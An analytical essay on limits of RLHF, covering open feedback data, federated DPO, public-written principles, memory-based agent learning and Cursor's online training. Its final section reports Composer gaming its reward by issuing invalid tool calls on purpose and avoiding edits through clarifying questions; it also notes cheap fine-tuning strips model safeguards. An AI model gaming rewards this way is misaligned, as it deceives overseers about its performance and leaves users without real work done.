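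Even this leaves out the computing used to generate synthetic training data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours for this on Frontier, an American government supercomputer. Frontier's processors are not directly comparable with the ones used for training, but generating the data caused slightly more carbon emissions than all the final training runs together. Ai2 also still relied on other developers' models. For the reasoning model's preference pairs, it used answers from a large Qwen model as the better ones and answers from a very small Qwen model as the worse ones. Both are open-weight, so other teams can repeat that step without permission from a company that keeps its models closed.

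### Open feedback

Public collections of human feedback are much smaller than the laboratories' private ones. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, gathered about 161,000 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 people before it closed in 2023. About nine in ten contributors who answered its survey were men. PRISM paid 1,500 people from 75 countries and recorded about 8,000 conversations. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 contains about 40,000 human comparisons, which would cost between $200,000 and $800,000 at the prices Lambert gives.

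Volunteers have little reason to keep contributing to a public dataset, because they do all the work of writing and rating answers while everyone benefits, including companies that give nothing back. Preference data also becomes outdated, so an open project needs a steady supply of new data.

*The Future of Open Human Feedback* (Don-Yehiya et al., 2024) proposes giving contributors something in return for their feedback. A community would use a model specialised for its needs and rate the model's answers. The ratings would improve that model and also enter a shared public pool. The plan seems sensible for a group with an unusual need, such as speakers of a language that commercial models handle badly. It is less likely to work for general conversation, where contributors would have to prefer the community's model to ChatGPT before their feedback had improved it.

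### Rented and volunteered computing

A small team can rent a cluster, along with the software that runs it, instead of buying one. Thinking Machines Lab launched one such service, Tinker, in October 2025. Customers write the training procedure and supply the data, and the company runs the training on an open-weight model.

Tinker keeps costs down with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on called an adapter instead of the whole network. If W is one of the model's tables of numbers, LoRA leaves W unchanged and uses W + BA, where B and A are much thinner tables. In an example from *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026), W has 589,824 numbers and the adapter has 12,288, about 2% as many.

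Prime Intellect, an American company, has tried using other people's computers for reinforcement learning. This suits reinforcement learning better than pre-training because most of the work is generating answers, and the machines that generate them don't need to communicate with one another. For INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, contributors' computers attempted maths and coding problems while central machines updated the policy. The company had to check that contributors had run the right model, since a dishonest contributor could return worthless answers and claim credit for the work.

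INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had already trained to reason, and improved on it only slightly. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3, released that November, on a single cluster of 512 processors, starting from a model that Z.ai had pre-trained. Volunteers' machines can do some of the work, but neither model is evidence that they can replace a cluster or remove the need for another company's base model.

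Cheap training also helps people who want to remove a model's safeguards. A company that rents out computers can refuse a customer or inspect a job, but nobody can do that once the weights are public and people can train the model on ordinary hardware. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. Misuse is therefore a stronger objection to publishing weights than to renting out computers.

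### Training without collecting the comparisons

All these approaches still put the preference data in one place. In federated learning, each participant, called a client, keeps its data and shares only changes to the model. A client might be a hospital, a law firm or a single phone. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, argue that this should become the normal way to do preference training. Their federated version of DPO repeats four steps:

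1. A central server sends every client the current policy.
2. Each client runs a few steps of DPO on its own preference pairs.
3. Each client sends back the change in its adapter, but not the pairs.
4. The server averages the changes and updates the shared policy.

The average gives each client a weight in proportion to its number of comparisons. If client i has nᵢ of them, its weight is

wᵢ = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N)

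and the whole system tries to minimise w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_N L_N, where Lᵢ is the DPO loss on client i's pairs.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a version without a server, which they call decentralised DPO. Each client averages its policy with its neighbours' policies and then takes a DPO step on its own data. The test used five clients in a ring, each weighting its own policy at 0.5 and each neighbour's at 0.25.

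Sending a whole model back and forth would be impractical, since a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 280 gigabytes at full precision. Adapters solve most of this problem, though Jiang and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the reduction. They say LoRA cuts the traffic for a 7-billion-parameter model about 2,000-fold, but the adapter size they report, 168 million parameters, implies a 42-fold cut. Ye and colleagues' adapter had 4.2 million parameters, 0.06% of the model. Even the larger adapter is about 670 megabytes, which a hospital or company could easily send.

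Ye and colleagues had already shown that the basic method works when clients agree. They divided public preference data among five clients and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with federated DPO. On safety data, the simplest version refused 39% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for a model trained on one client's data and 16% for the starting model. But they divided the data at random, so there were no systematic differences between clients for averaging to hide.

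### What happens when the reference models differ?

DPO measures a policy against a reference, which is normally the model that training started from. Jiang and colleagues define "reference drift" as the problem of clients using different references. Suppose two clients agree that a formal answer is worth one point more than a plain one, with β at 0.5. The first client's reference gives the formal answer 60% of the time and the second's gives it 40%. By the closed-form solution, the first client's ideal policy would give the formal answer 92% of the time and the second's 83%, so they pull the shared policy towards different targets even though their preferences are the same.

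Jiang and colleagues claim that drift can stop training altogether, but their example doesn't support this. In the example, two clients want opposite answers, and each has a reference that already leans its own way. Their updates cancel out, so the shared policy doesn't move. Jiang and colleagues say this wouldn't happen with a common reference. But if both clients start from the same policy and use it as their reference, their updates are still equal and opposite, so the deadlock comes from the clients' disagreement rather than their references.

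The proposed remedy, called a synchronised reference update, makes the current shared policy every client's new reference every few rounds. This keeps the references identical but weakens the limit on how far the policy can move from the original model. If training reached the ideal policy both before and after one reset, the effect would be the same as halving β. A simpler solution is to give every client the same reference and never change it, as Ye and colleagues did.

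Jiang and colleagues report a tiny experiment in an appendix. The model had 16 million parameters and no pre-trained weights. They trained only 4,096 adapter parameters, using 120 preference pairs spread over five simulated clients.

| Arrangement | DPO loss after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| All data in one place | about 0.42 |
| No server, references never reset | about 0.55 |
| Server, with resets | about 0.62 |
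| Server, without resets | 0.68–0.70 |
| No server, with resets | 0.68–0.70 |

A policy identical to its reference has a loss of 0.69, so the last two arrangements seem to have learned almost nothing. Resets lowered the loss when there was a server but raised it when there wasn't. However, a reset makes the policy and its reference the same, which returns the loss to 0.69. If each loss was measured against the latest reference, the rows with resets aren't comparable with the others. Without added privacy noise, the two serverless versions ranked held-out pairs about equally well, which suggests that the gap in their losses is at least partly an artefact. Jiang and colleagues say that the results demonstrate the phenomena and are not evidence that the method is ready to use.

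### Nine hundred comparisons against one hundred

Suppose one group supplies 900 comparisons that favour formal answers and another supplies 100 that favour plain ones. If federated training weights the groups by data size, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The training objective is then the average loss over all 1,000 comparisons, the same as if a single company had collected them. The ideal model is therefore also the same, even though each group holds its own data.

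The smaller group can be worse off than its 10% influence suggests. Fitting a 90% preference for formal answers with the Bradley–Terry model requires a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. If the starting model uses each style half the time and β is 1, the ideal policy gives formal answers 90% of the time. If β is 0.5, it gives them 98.8% of the time, so people who want plain answers get them about once in 80 attempts.

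The server could instead give each group the same weight. The reward gap would then be zero, and the model would go on using each style half the time. This seems fairer to the smaller group, but each of its comparisons would count nine times as much as one from the larger group. Equal weighting may be reasonable if the groups are two countries, but it would also let a company get ten votes by splitting itself into ten clients.

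In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared several ways to combine groups' rewards. They treated countries as groups and, using 2,554 questions from international opinion surveys, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to predict each country's answers. The server used the average reward, the lowest, the highest, or an adaptive mixture that gives more weight to countries for which the model has performed badly. When the model had to predict what share of people would choose each answer, the method of combining rewards made little difference.

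The differences were larger when it had to rank the answers. With the reward that Srewa and colleagues recommend for this task, the adaptive mixture had the best average score, 0.61 against 0.58 for plain averaging. They say the mixture also does the most for the worst-served country, but their results table shows that country scoring 0.45 with the mixture and 0.47 with plain averaging. Their plain average gives each country the same weight, so they didn't test the more common practice of weighting by data size.

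Another option is to stop looking for one policy that suits everybody. Jiang and Sarkar let clients share a base model while each keeps a private adapter for its own preferences. They start from an earlier analysis, *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), in which the limit on the training error includes a term proportional to

κ² = the average over clients of ‖client's gradient − average gradient‖²

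A gradient is the direction in which a client's data would move the model, so κ² measures how much these directions differ between clients. With a fixed step size, more training does not remove this term. If the adapters account for some of the differences, a smaller number replaces κ², but the limit gains another term because the adapters are never perfectly trained.

They tested this on five clients with 120 pairs each, using a model of 82 million parameters. Their measure of disagreement fell by 85% to 90% during training, partly because training reduces it anyway. The personalised models ranked about 80% of pairs correctly, roughly the same as ordinary federated DPO, but these were the same pairs the clients had trained on. The test is therefore better evidence for the mathematics than for the claim that people would get answers they like more.

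Grouping similar clients is a compromise between one model for all and one for each. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) describes FedBiscuit, a system that trains a separate reward model for each group of clients and combines the models' votes on every pair of answers. In the example, the formal and plain groups would have one vote each instead of 900 and 100. But the votes still train a single language model, so it can't satisfy every group when they disagree.

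### Three arguments for keeping data local

Jiang and colleagues base their case on privacy, pluralism and robustness. The privacy argument is the strongest. A doctor's judgement of a medical answer may reveal something about a patient, and the hospital may have no right to send it to an AI company. Federated training lets the hospital take part anyway. It doesn't guarantee privacy, because a model can memorise its training data and an update can reveal the data that produced it. Clients can hide individual comparisons by adding random noise to their updates, a technique called differential privacy, but the noise makes learning harder.

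DPO may be especially sensitive to this noise because its updates depend on the difference between two quantities that can be nearly equal. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the number of comparisons a client needs grows with 1/ε², where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Halving ε would require four times as many comparisons, which a client with 900 comparisons could manage more easily than one with 100. Jiang and colleagues call the federated approach "architecturally compliant" with privacy law, but say that compliance depends on consent, contracts and how each system works.

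On pluralism, they argue that a hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh could contribute without giving up its data. This would probably bring in people whom the large vendors never reach. But contributors may still have little influence, as in the 900-to-100 example, and a small clinic would also need hardware and someone to run the training. Diverse feedback can also be collected without federated training. PRISM reached people in 75 countries and stored all their feedback centrally.

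The robustness argument is weaker. Jiang and colleagues say that central pipelines become disproportionately expensive as they grow, but give no cost figures. They also say that an attacker who corrupts a central dataset damages every model trained on it, while a malicious client affects only its own contribution. This assumes the server can limit the size of that contribution. If clients report how much data they have and the server can't access the data, an attacker who claims 9,000 comparisons in the earlier example would get a weight of 0.9.

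The server can guard against attackers by discarding unusual updates, for example by taking the median client's value for each parameter instead of the average. But if only one of ten honest clients wants plain answers, the median would ignore that client. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method can reliably tell an attacker from a community with unusual but sincere views. A company that holds all the comparisons can at least read them and look for harmful patterns, as Movva and colleagues did with Chatbot Arena votes.

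Removing the server makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a model trained by dozens of clients gives dangerous advice, no single organisation approved the result or can withdraw it. Jiang and colleagues reply that the clients could be known institutions, keep records that nobody can alter, and appoint a few of themselves as auditors. These seem like good rules, but they restore some central control, and Jiang and colleagues accept that a nearly decentralised system is the realistic aim.

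### Asking the public to write the principles

People can also influence a model without supplying training data, by helping to write the principles it learns from. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI system. The project, Collective Constitutional AI, used an online tool that groups voters by their opinions and identifies statements with support across the groups. The researchers turned these statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it with the method described earlier. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The resulting model showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did about as well in maths and language.

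In 2025, OpenAI tried something similar with the rules for a larger model. It asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers, compared their views with its written specification for model behaviour, and adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested.

Written principles can satisfy people with different preferences better than averaged comparisons can. People who want formal answers and people who want plain ones might both support a rule that the model should match the user's style, whereas a vote between the two styles would satisfy only one group. Collecting a few thousand votes on principles also costs far less than collecting hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

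But the public influences only the text of the rules. In both projects, the company decided whom to ask, how to turn their views into rules and whether to use the result in a product. People may also agree on a vague principle but disagree about what it requires in practice, and the outcome then depends on how the AI judge applies it.

### The price of representing everyone

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue that developers face a trilemma, because no version of RLHF can closely represent diverse human values, withstand manipulation and changing conditions, and keep computation manageable all at once. For example, the median defence against poisoned updates is robust and takes little computation, but it ignores the minority.

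Their formal claim is that representing a global population closely and robustly takes a number of operations at least proportional to

2^d / (ε² × n × δ)

Here d is the number of features of a situation that might affect what people want, and n appears to be the size of the population. ε is the allowed error in representing people's values, and δ is the allowed chance of failure under attack or changed conditions. The number 2^d matters most. If 50 yes-or-no features could each change the right answer, there would be about a thousand trillion different situations, and nobody could collect judgements on all of them.

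The argument has several problems. Real preferences usually carry over from one situation to another. For example, someone who likes plain answers about tax probably likes them about housing too. Sahoo and colleagues admit that their "complexity sketches" assume the worst case and may overstate the cost, and that they haven't tested the claim on real systems. The cost in their formula also falls as n rises, which is odd because they say elsewhere that larger populations need more data.

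Their definition of representation requires only that the reward model correctly estimate how much people value a policy on average. Suppose nine people in ten want formal answers, and each person values a policy at 1 if it uses their preferred style and 0 if it doesn't. A model that always answers formally has an average value of 0.9. If the reward model also estimates 0.9, the error is zero and the policy counts as perfectly representative, although a tenth of the population never gets the style it wants.

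Sahoo and colleagues estimate that true global representation would take 10 million to 100 million samples, and say that current systems use only 1,000 to 10,000. Their figure for current systems is much too low for a large laboratory, since Meta used 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. At Lambert's prices, 10 million to 100 million samples would cost between $50 million and $2 billion. The largest developers could afford the lower end, but few others could. Sahoo and colleagues worry that the cost of full representation could itself concentrate AI development.

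Sahoo and colleagues suggest less demanding alternatives that give up part of the goal. A developer could aim to satisfy a short list of widely shared values, such as human rights, or defend only against likely attacks. It could combine separate modules for different regions with one set of safety rules for everyone. It could also ask people only the questions on which the model predicts they will disagree. In the earlier example, it would ask mostly about formality and very little about matters where the two groups want the same thing. Sahoo and colleagues warn that companies might use the trilemma to excuse biased models, and say that current systems could improve a great deal before reaching the limit it describes.

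## Do models really stop improving after training?

The fourth criticism of RLHF is that a released model stops improving. It normally keeps the weights (parameters) it had when training ended, while people's views and circumstances change. Even a model that represented everybody's preferences at release could therefore stop doing so later.

### What release fixes

What a user types into a chatbot doesn't change the weights of the version they are using. The reward model was used to train those weights and usually plays no part in answering users. The comparisons it learned from are also fixed, and record what particular labellers preferred at a particular time.

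Other parts of the product can change. The developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, as OpenAI did to curb GPT-4o's flattery. It can also connect the model to a search engine or a company's documents. Some models can keep notes. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of how models handle very long inputs, describes memory tools that let a model create, read, edit and delete files that persist between conversations. The developer can also replace the model with a later version.

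Research on continual learning, which aims to let a model keep learning without losing what it knows, has traditionally ignored most of this. According to Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, the field assumed that learning happens before release, that the weights hold whatever the model has learned, and that learning means adjusting those weights step by step to reduce errors. They regard all three as choices that researchers could have made differently. A model can be static by the traditional definition while the system around it learns.

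### Coaching that lasts one session

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made this criticism in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good at this work by noticing small things and learning what his audience liked. Models could improve in a similar way only within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its early suggestions were bad. They got better once he had shown it his own version of a paragraph, but the improvement lasted only until the session ended.

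Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each failure, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from the notes. He expects automatic summaries of past sessions to fail for the same reason. When he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it often undid an improvement they had worked out together because its summary left out the reason for the change. He gave even odds that by 2032 a model would learn office work on the job as easily as a person does.

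In a reply to the essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the difference is one of degree. People mostly learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly, and a model could learn the same way through reinforcement learning. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. He also thinks that some fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that nobody has yet made this easy to do. If so, Patel's problems were due more to the products available in 2025 than to the limits of language models.

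### Advice that nobody has tried

Like Patel, Silver and Sutton (2025) object in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that language models work in short episodes and carry little or nothing from one to the next. They argue more broadly that agents (AI systems that act as well as answer) should learn from a continuous stream of experience, as a health assistant might if it followed someone's sleep and exercise for months.

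Silver and Sutton also object to human feedback itself, because a labeller judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert comparing two cake recipes, for example, has to guess which cake will taste better. If the experts underrate a good recipe, the model learns to avoid it, so their judgement limits what the model can discover. Silver and Sutton would instead use "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the model acted, such as a student's exam results or the eater's opinion of the cake.

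Human judgement does limit how far this training can improve a model, but the limit is higher than it may sound, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In programming and maths, laboratories also avoid the limit when they train on verifiable rewards. Grounded rewards have their own problems. Silver and Sutton's examples of these rewards include "likes", which carry the same risk of encouraging flattery as ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings.

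In a footnote to their essay, they count an agent as learning if it adapts to feedback by any means, including through the text in its prompt. By that definition, a model with fixed weights can still learn from experience.

### How a preference dataset goes out of date

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents the version of the criticism that applies most directly to RLHF. It says that traditional RLHF makes a single pass over a fixed set of preferences, so the developer must repeat the whole process to add new ones. This is impractical when a new law, a change in social norms or a newly discovered fault calls for a small correction.

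In an invented example, a laboratory trains a chatbot that can't search the web. When someone asks about the last train home, the chatbot can either give a time or send the user to the railway's website. Any time it gives is a guess, so labellers prefer the website in 900 of 1,000 comparisons. The laboratory then adds a search tool. The times are now correct and 90% of people prefer to get them, but the dataset still contains the old comparisons, which favour the website.

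Suppose the laboratory adds 100 new comparisons to the old ones, and the website has now won 910 of the 1,100. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its lead in reward falls from ln(900/100), about 2.2, to ln(910/190), about 1.6. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.5, the ideal policy still sends people to the website 96% of the time, down from 99%. The laboratory would need 1,000 new comparisons to make the two answers equally likely, unless it discards the old ones or gives the new ones more weight.

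Discarding old preferences is easy in this case, but harder when one protects people, such as a reluctance to guess the dose of a medicine. Chen and colleagues point out that an answer people newly prefer in one culture may break an older safety rule, so somebody has to decide which preference takes priority. They find that most methods for updating preferences deal with models forgetting old behaviour but don't resolve these conflicts.

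Their description of standard practice is too simple for the large laboratories. Meta, for example, collected new comparisons for every round of Llama 2. A developer can also correct some outdated preferences without retraining. In the train example, a line in the system prompt telling the model to search for timetables might be enough if it overrides the habit learned in training, though changing the habit itself requires changing the weights.

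### Replacing the model

Developers do change the weights, by training and releasing new versions. A person who uses ChatGPT for a year sees it improve, even though each version stays the same. Frequent releases largely address the criticism that users are stuck with whatever a laboratory knew on one date, at least for laboratories that can afford to keep repeating the process.

New versions don't answer Patel's point. Each one learns what the laboratory chose to teach it, from feedback that combines many people's preferences, so it won't learn why one podcast prefers a certain kind of clip. Not all the changes are improvements, either, as the spread of OpenAI's goblins showed.

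What users have taught an old version of a model can also be less useful to a new one. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a finding that a model given another model's stored notes may do worse than with no notes, because the notes contain the first model's habits as well as facts about the task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports a partial fix, a method whose notes lose 4% to 7% less performance than those of earlier methods when they pass from a strong model to a weak one.

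### Learning from notes

The stronger reply is that a model can learn from its own work by writing things down. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a system called ACE that maintains a "playbook" of short notes. The same language model fills three roles:

1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt, and marks which notes helped or misled it.
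2. The reflector studies the attempt and works out what to learn from it.
3. The curator turns these lessons into a few new notes. Ordinary software then adds them to the playbook, keeps count of how often each note has helped or harmed, and removes near-duplicates.

The reflector doesn't need the right answer if the task provides its own feedback, such as an error message when a program fails.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores more general lessons. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. The system then records a useful strategy from a success or a warning from a failure. Before the next task, it finds the notes closest in meaning to the new request and adds them to the prompt.

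| System and test | Model | Score without notes | Score with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, everyday apps such as email | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 59.5% |
| ReasoningBank, tasks on websites | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| ReasoningBank, tasks on websites | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| ReasoningBank, tasks on websites | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| ReasoningBank, software repairs | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
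| ReasoningBank, software repairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

No weights changed in any of these tests. ACE's score includes some practice on separate tasks beforehand, but without it the model still reached 56.1% by learning during the test, always attempting a task before learning from it. ReasoningBank improved even though its judge was right only 72.7% of the time on a set of shopping tasks. On those tasks, the agent succeeded 46.5% of the time with notes from successes alone and 49.7% when it also had notes from failures.

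On the shopping tasks, a single attempt with notes had a success rate of 49.7%, compared with 42.2% for the best of five attempts without notes. This is a rough test of whether the extra effort would be better spent retrying each task. *Hippo* (2026), which presents another memory system, recommends retries as a standard comparison.

In ACE and ReasoningBank, each attempt starts from written notes on earlier ones, which is almost exactly how Patel's saxophone teacher works. Patel is therefore too pessimistic about knowledge that people can put into words, such as where a shop's website keeps its order history. His analogy may still hold for an editor's taste, which is much harder to write down and which neither project tested.

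A later paper, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, automates more of the process by also revising the procedure for writing the notes. Its method produced between 1,500 and 86,000 tokens of text, depending on the task, and needed 4.8 times fewer practice attempts than ACE.

### What happens as the notes grow?

Notes can fail by getting too short. An earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had the model rewrite all of its notes at every step. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the notes had reached 18,282 tokens after 60 steps, and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no notes. This is an extreme case of Patel's complaint about summaries, and ACE makes small edits to avoid this problem.

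Keeping everything causes a different problem. *Hippo* tested a simple system that saved lessons from every success and failure and never consolidated them. It helped at first, but the gains shrank as experience accumulated, and performance eventually fell below that of an agent with no memory. Hippo's own system compares several attempts at a task before deciding what to keep, and it consolidates older notes. It did better while storing far fewer experiences. Discarding notes may do little harm, since *Mem²Evolve* (2026) found that a fairly small initial memory supplied most of the gain and that enlarging it added less and less. ReasoningBank adds notes without merging or removing any, so its advantage might not last through thousands of tasks.

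*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that run for long periods, describes a benchmark by Asawa and colleagues in which the tasks shared a hidden pattern that only a system with some kind of memory could exploit. Purpose-built memory systems did not reliably help, and several did worse than leaving the recent history in the prompt. The survey also describes work by Shu and colleagues, who found that ordinary sequences of test tasks can hide the harm memory does. They could see the harm only when they controlled how often the agent could reuse what it had learned.

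Poor feedback can also make a model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on labelling terms in financial documents, with 139 possible labels. When the system learned the right answer after each attempt, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7%. Without the answers, it fell to 67.3%, because the model added unreliable lessons to its playbook. This weakens the reply to critics of RLHF in particular, because developers rely on human preferences mostly where no automatic check exists, and there an agent will often have no clear sign of whether it did well.

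### Do lessons carry over to new tasks?

Most experiments make transfer look easier than it is. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) observes that researchers usually test these agents within a single benchmark or kind of task. ReasoningBank's evidence from harder cases is thin. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues highlight a gain on tasks that involve several websites, but there were only 29 such tasks, and the notes helped each model complete one or two more. In a separate test on unfamiliar kinds of website, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 1.6% of tasks with notes and 1.0% without.

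The clearest positive result comes from *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026). An agent's failures on 16 tasks produced nine sets of notes, which the researchers tested on 86 tasks not used to write them. Eight sets raised the success rate. The agent never consulted the ninth, so it serves as an accidental control. The paper reports an improvement of 9 to 17 percentage points, but only where the new tasks still produced the kind of failure the notes addressed. On airline tasks there was less for the notes to fix, and agents consulted them less often.

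An agent's notes may transfer badly between users whose work differs. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) swapped the memories of agents that served two users whose tasks overlapped very little. Once the agents could revise the borrowed notes, they did about as well as agents that had started with none and built up their own, so the borrowed notes did no lasting harm but gave no clear head start.

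*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that a relevant note that worked on a similar task can still be wrong for the present one. A robot might remember the right way to fetch a cup and fail because somebody has since closed the cupboard. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *MemGym* that memory systems developed for chat, which mostly need to remember facts about a user, work poorly in coding and web browsing.

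Newer benchmarks are designed to measure these effects directly. *PATH-Bench* (2026) gives agents a history of mainly helpful or mainly harmful tasks, then tests how they handle the next task and whether they have got worse at old ones. This should help distinguish an agent that has learned something from one that happened to get a convenient sequence of tasks.

### Which version of "static" survives?

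If "model" means the product people use, it keeps improving after training ends. A single version with fixed weights can also improve, as ACE and ReasoningBank did at their tasks during use. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) states the problem more fairly, saying that current agents can't *reliably* improve from experience over long deployments. They tend to improve when similar problems recur, when they can tell whether they succeeded, and when something keeps their notes in order.

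Patel's version of the claim holds up better than the general one. He wanted an AI video editor that would understand his channel after six months as well as a human colleague would. The experiments with memory covered at most a few hundred tasks, nearly all with goals a program could check, and none involved coaching an agent on taste for months. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gets closer to his question by scoring the results of professional tasks and letting each system decide what to remember.

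Little of this is unique to RLHF. A model trained entirely on verifiable rewards has fixed weights after release too, and would lose Patel's advice just as quickly. RLHF adds a more specific problem because it also fixes labellers' opinions in the weights. Labellers who were right to prefer the railway's website in 2024 may be wrong now, whereas a proof that was correct then still is. A note or system prompt can describe the change, but it has to be included in every conversation and work against a habit that training has reinforced.

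## Can models keep learning after release, and at what risk?

Most developers update a model's weights in large, infrequent steps. In *ALCHEMIST*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that companies typically pool user data for weeks or months before training on it, while preferences shift and facts go out of date. In online continual learning, a developer makes small, frequent updates. The developer deploys a model, trains it on users' responses, and then deploys the updated version to collect the next batch of responses.

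### What stands in the way

The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages earlier abilities. The same weights support many abilities, so an update that improves one can disturb others. Hou and colleagues' survey of continual learning cites an experiment in which repeated fine-tuning weakened models' domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost more. Some of the loss may be recoverable, since another study the survey cites found that models sometimes keep the knowledge but stop applying it to the task. That study also found that freezing the network's bottom layers largely prevents this.

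Chen and colleagues sort the traditional remedies into three families. Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training, regularisation penalises changes to parameters that matter for old tasks, and architectural methods put new knowledge in separate modules. Rehearsal is the most direct, and OpenAI used a form of it when it mixed pre-training updates into InstructGPT's RLHF. But rehearsal requires the developer to keep the old data, which privacy rules may forbid, and a team that starts from someone else's open-weight model may never have had that data.

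A network can also lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each involving telling two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. Resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values throughout training kept the network able to learn. The work did not involve large language models, so it suggests only that they may have the same problem. A developer that released a new version every five hours would make 2,000 updates in 14 months, although each update would involve a much smaller change than a new task.

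Feedback from users is plentiful but hard to interpret. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first tuned Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. Feedback can also contain private information, and some users may deliberately reward bad answers.

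The last obstacle is that every new version needs testing. Suppose 80% of rated conversations with the old version get four or five stars. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 82% with the new version, a developer needs about 6,000 ratings for each version. If users rate one conversation in 100, the developer needs about 600,000 conversations with each.

### How Cursor trains on its users' responses

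Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already updates models in this way. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

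0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by making no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

To improve the model, Cursor estimates the direction in which the average reward rises fastest:

∇J = average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward and π is the policy. For each action, the update shifts the weights to make that action more likely, by an amount that depends on its reward. The average must be taken over actions by the current policy, so data collected before an update no longer gives a correct estimate afterwards. Cursor therefore gives users the new version and collects fresh responses. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5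 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. They benefit mostly from seeing fewer suggestions they don't want.

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar loop for Composer, an agent that writes and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the steps:

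1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards.
2. It uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

The cycle takes about five hours. In tests comparing versions on real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The figures for both models are the company's own, and it gives no margins of error.

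Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to issue one on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures. It discovered the second when monitoring showed a drop in the editing rate, and changed the reward.

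Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will notice. That is plausible for a programmer whose agent keeps asking questions, but less so when the user can't see the failure or enjoys the answer.

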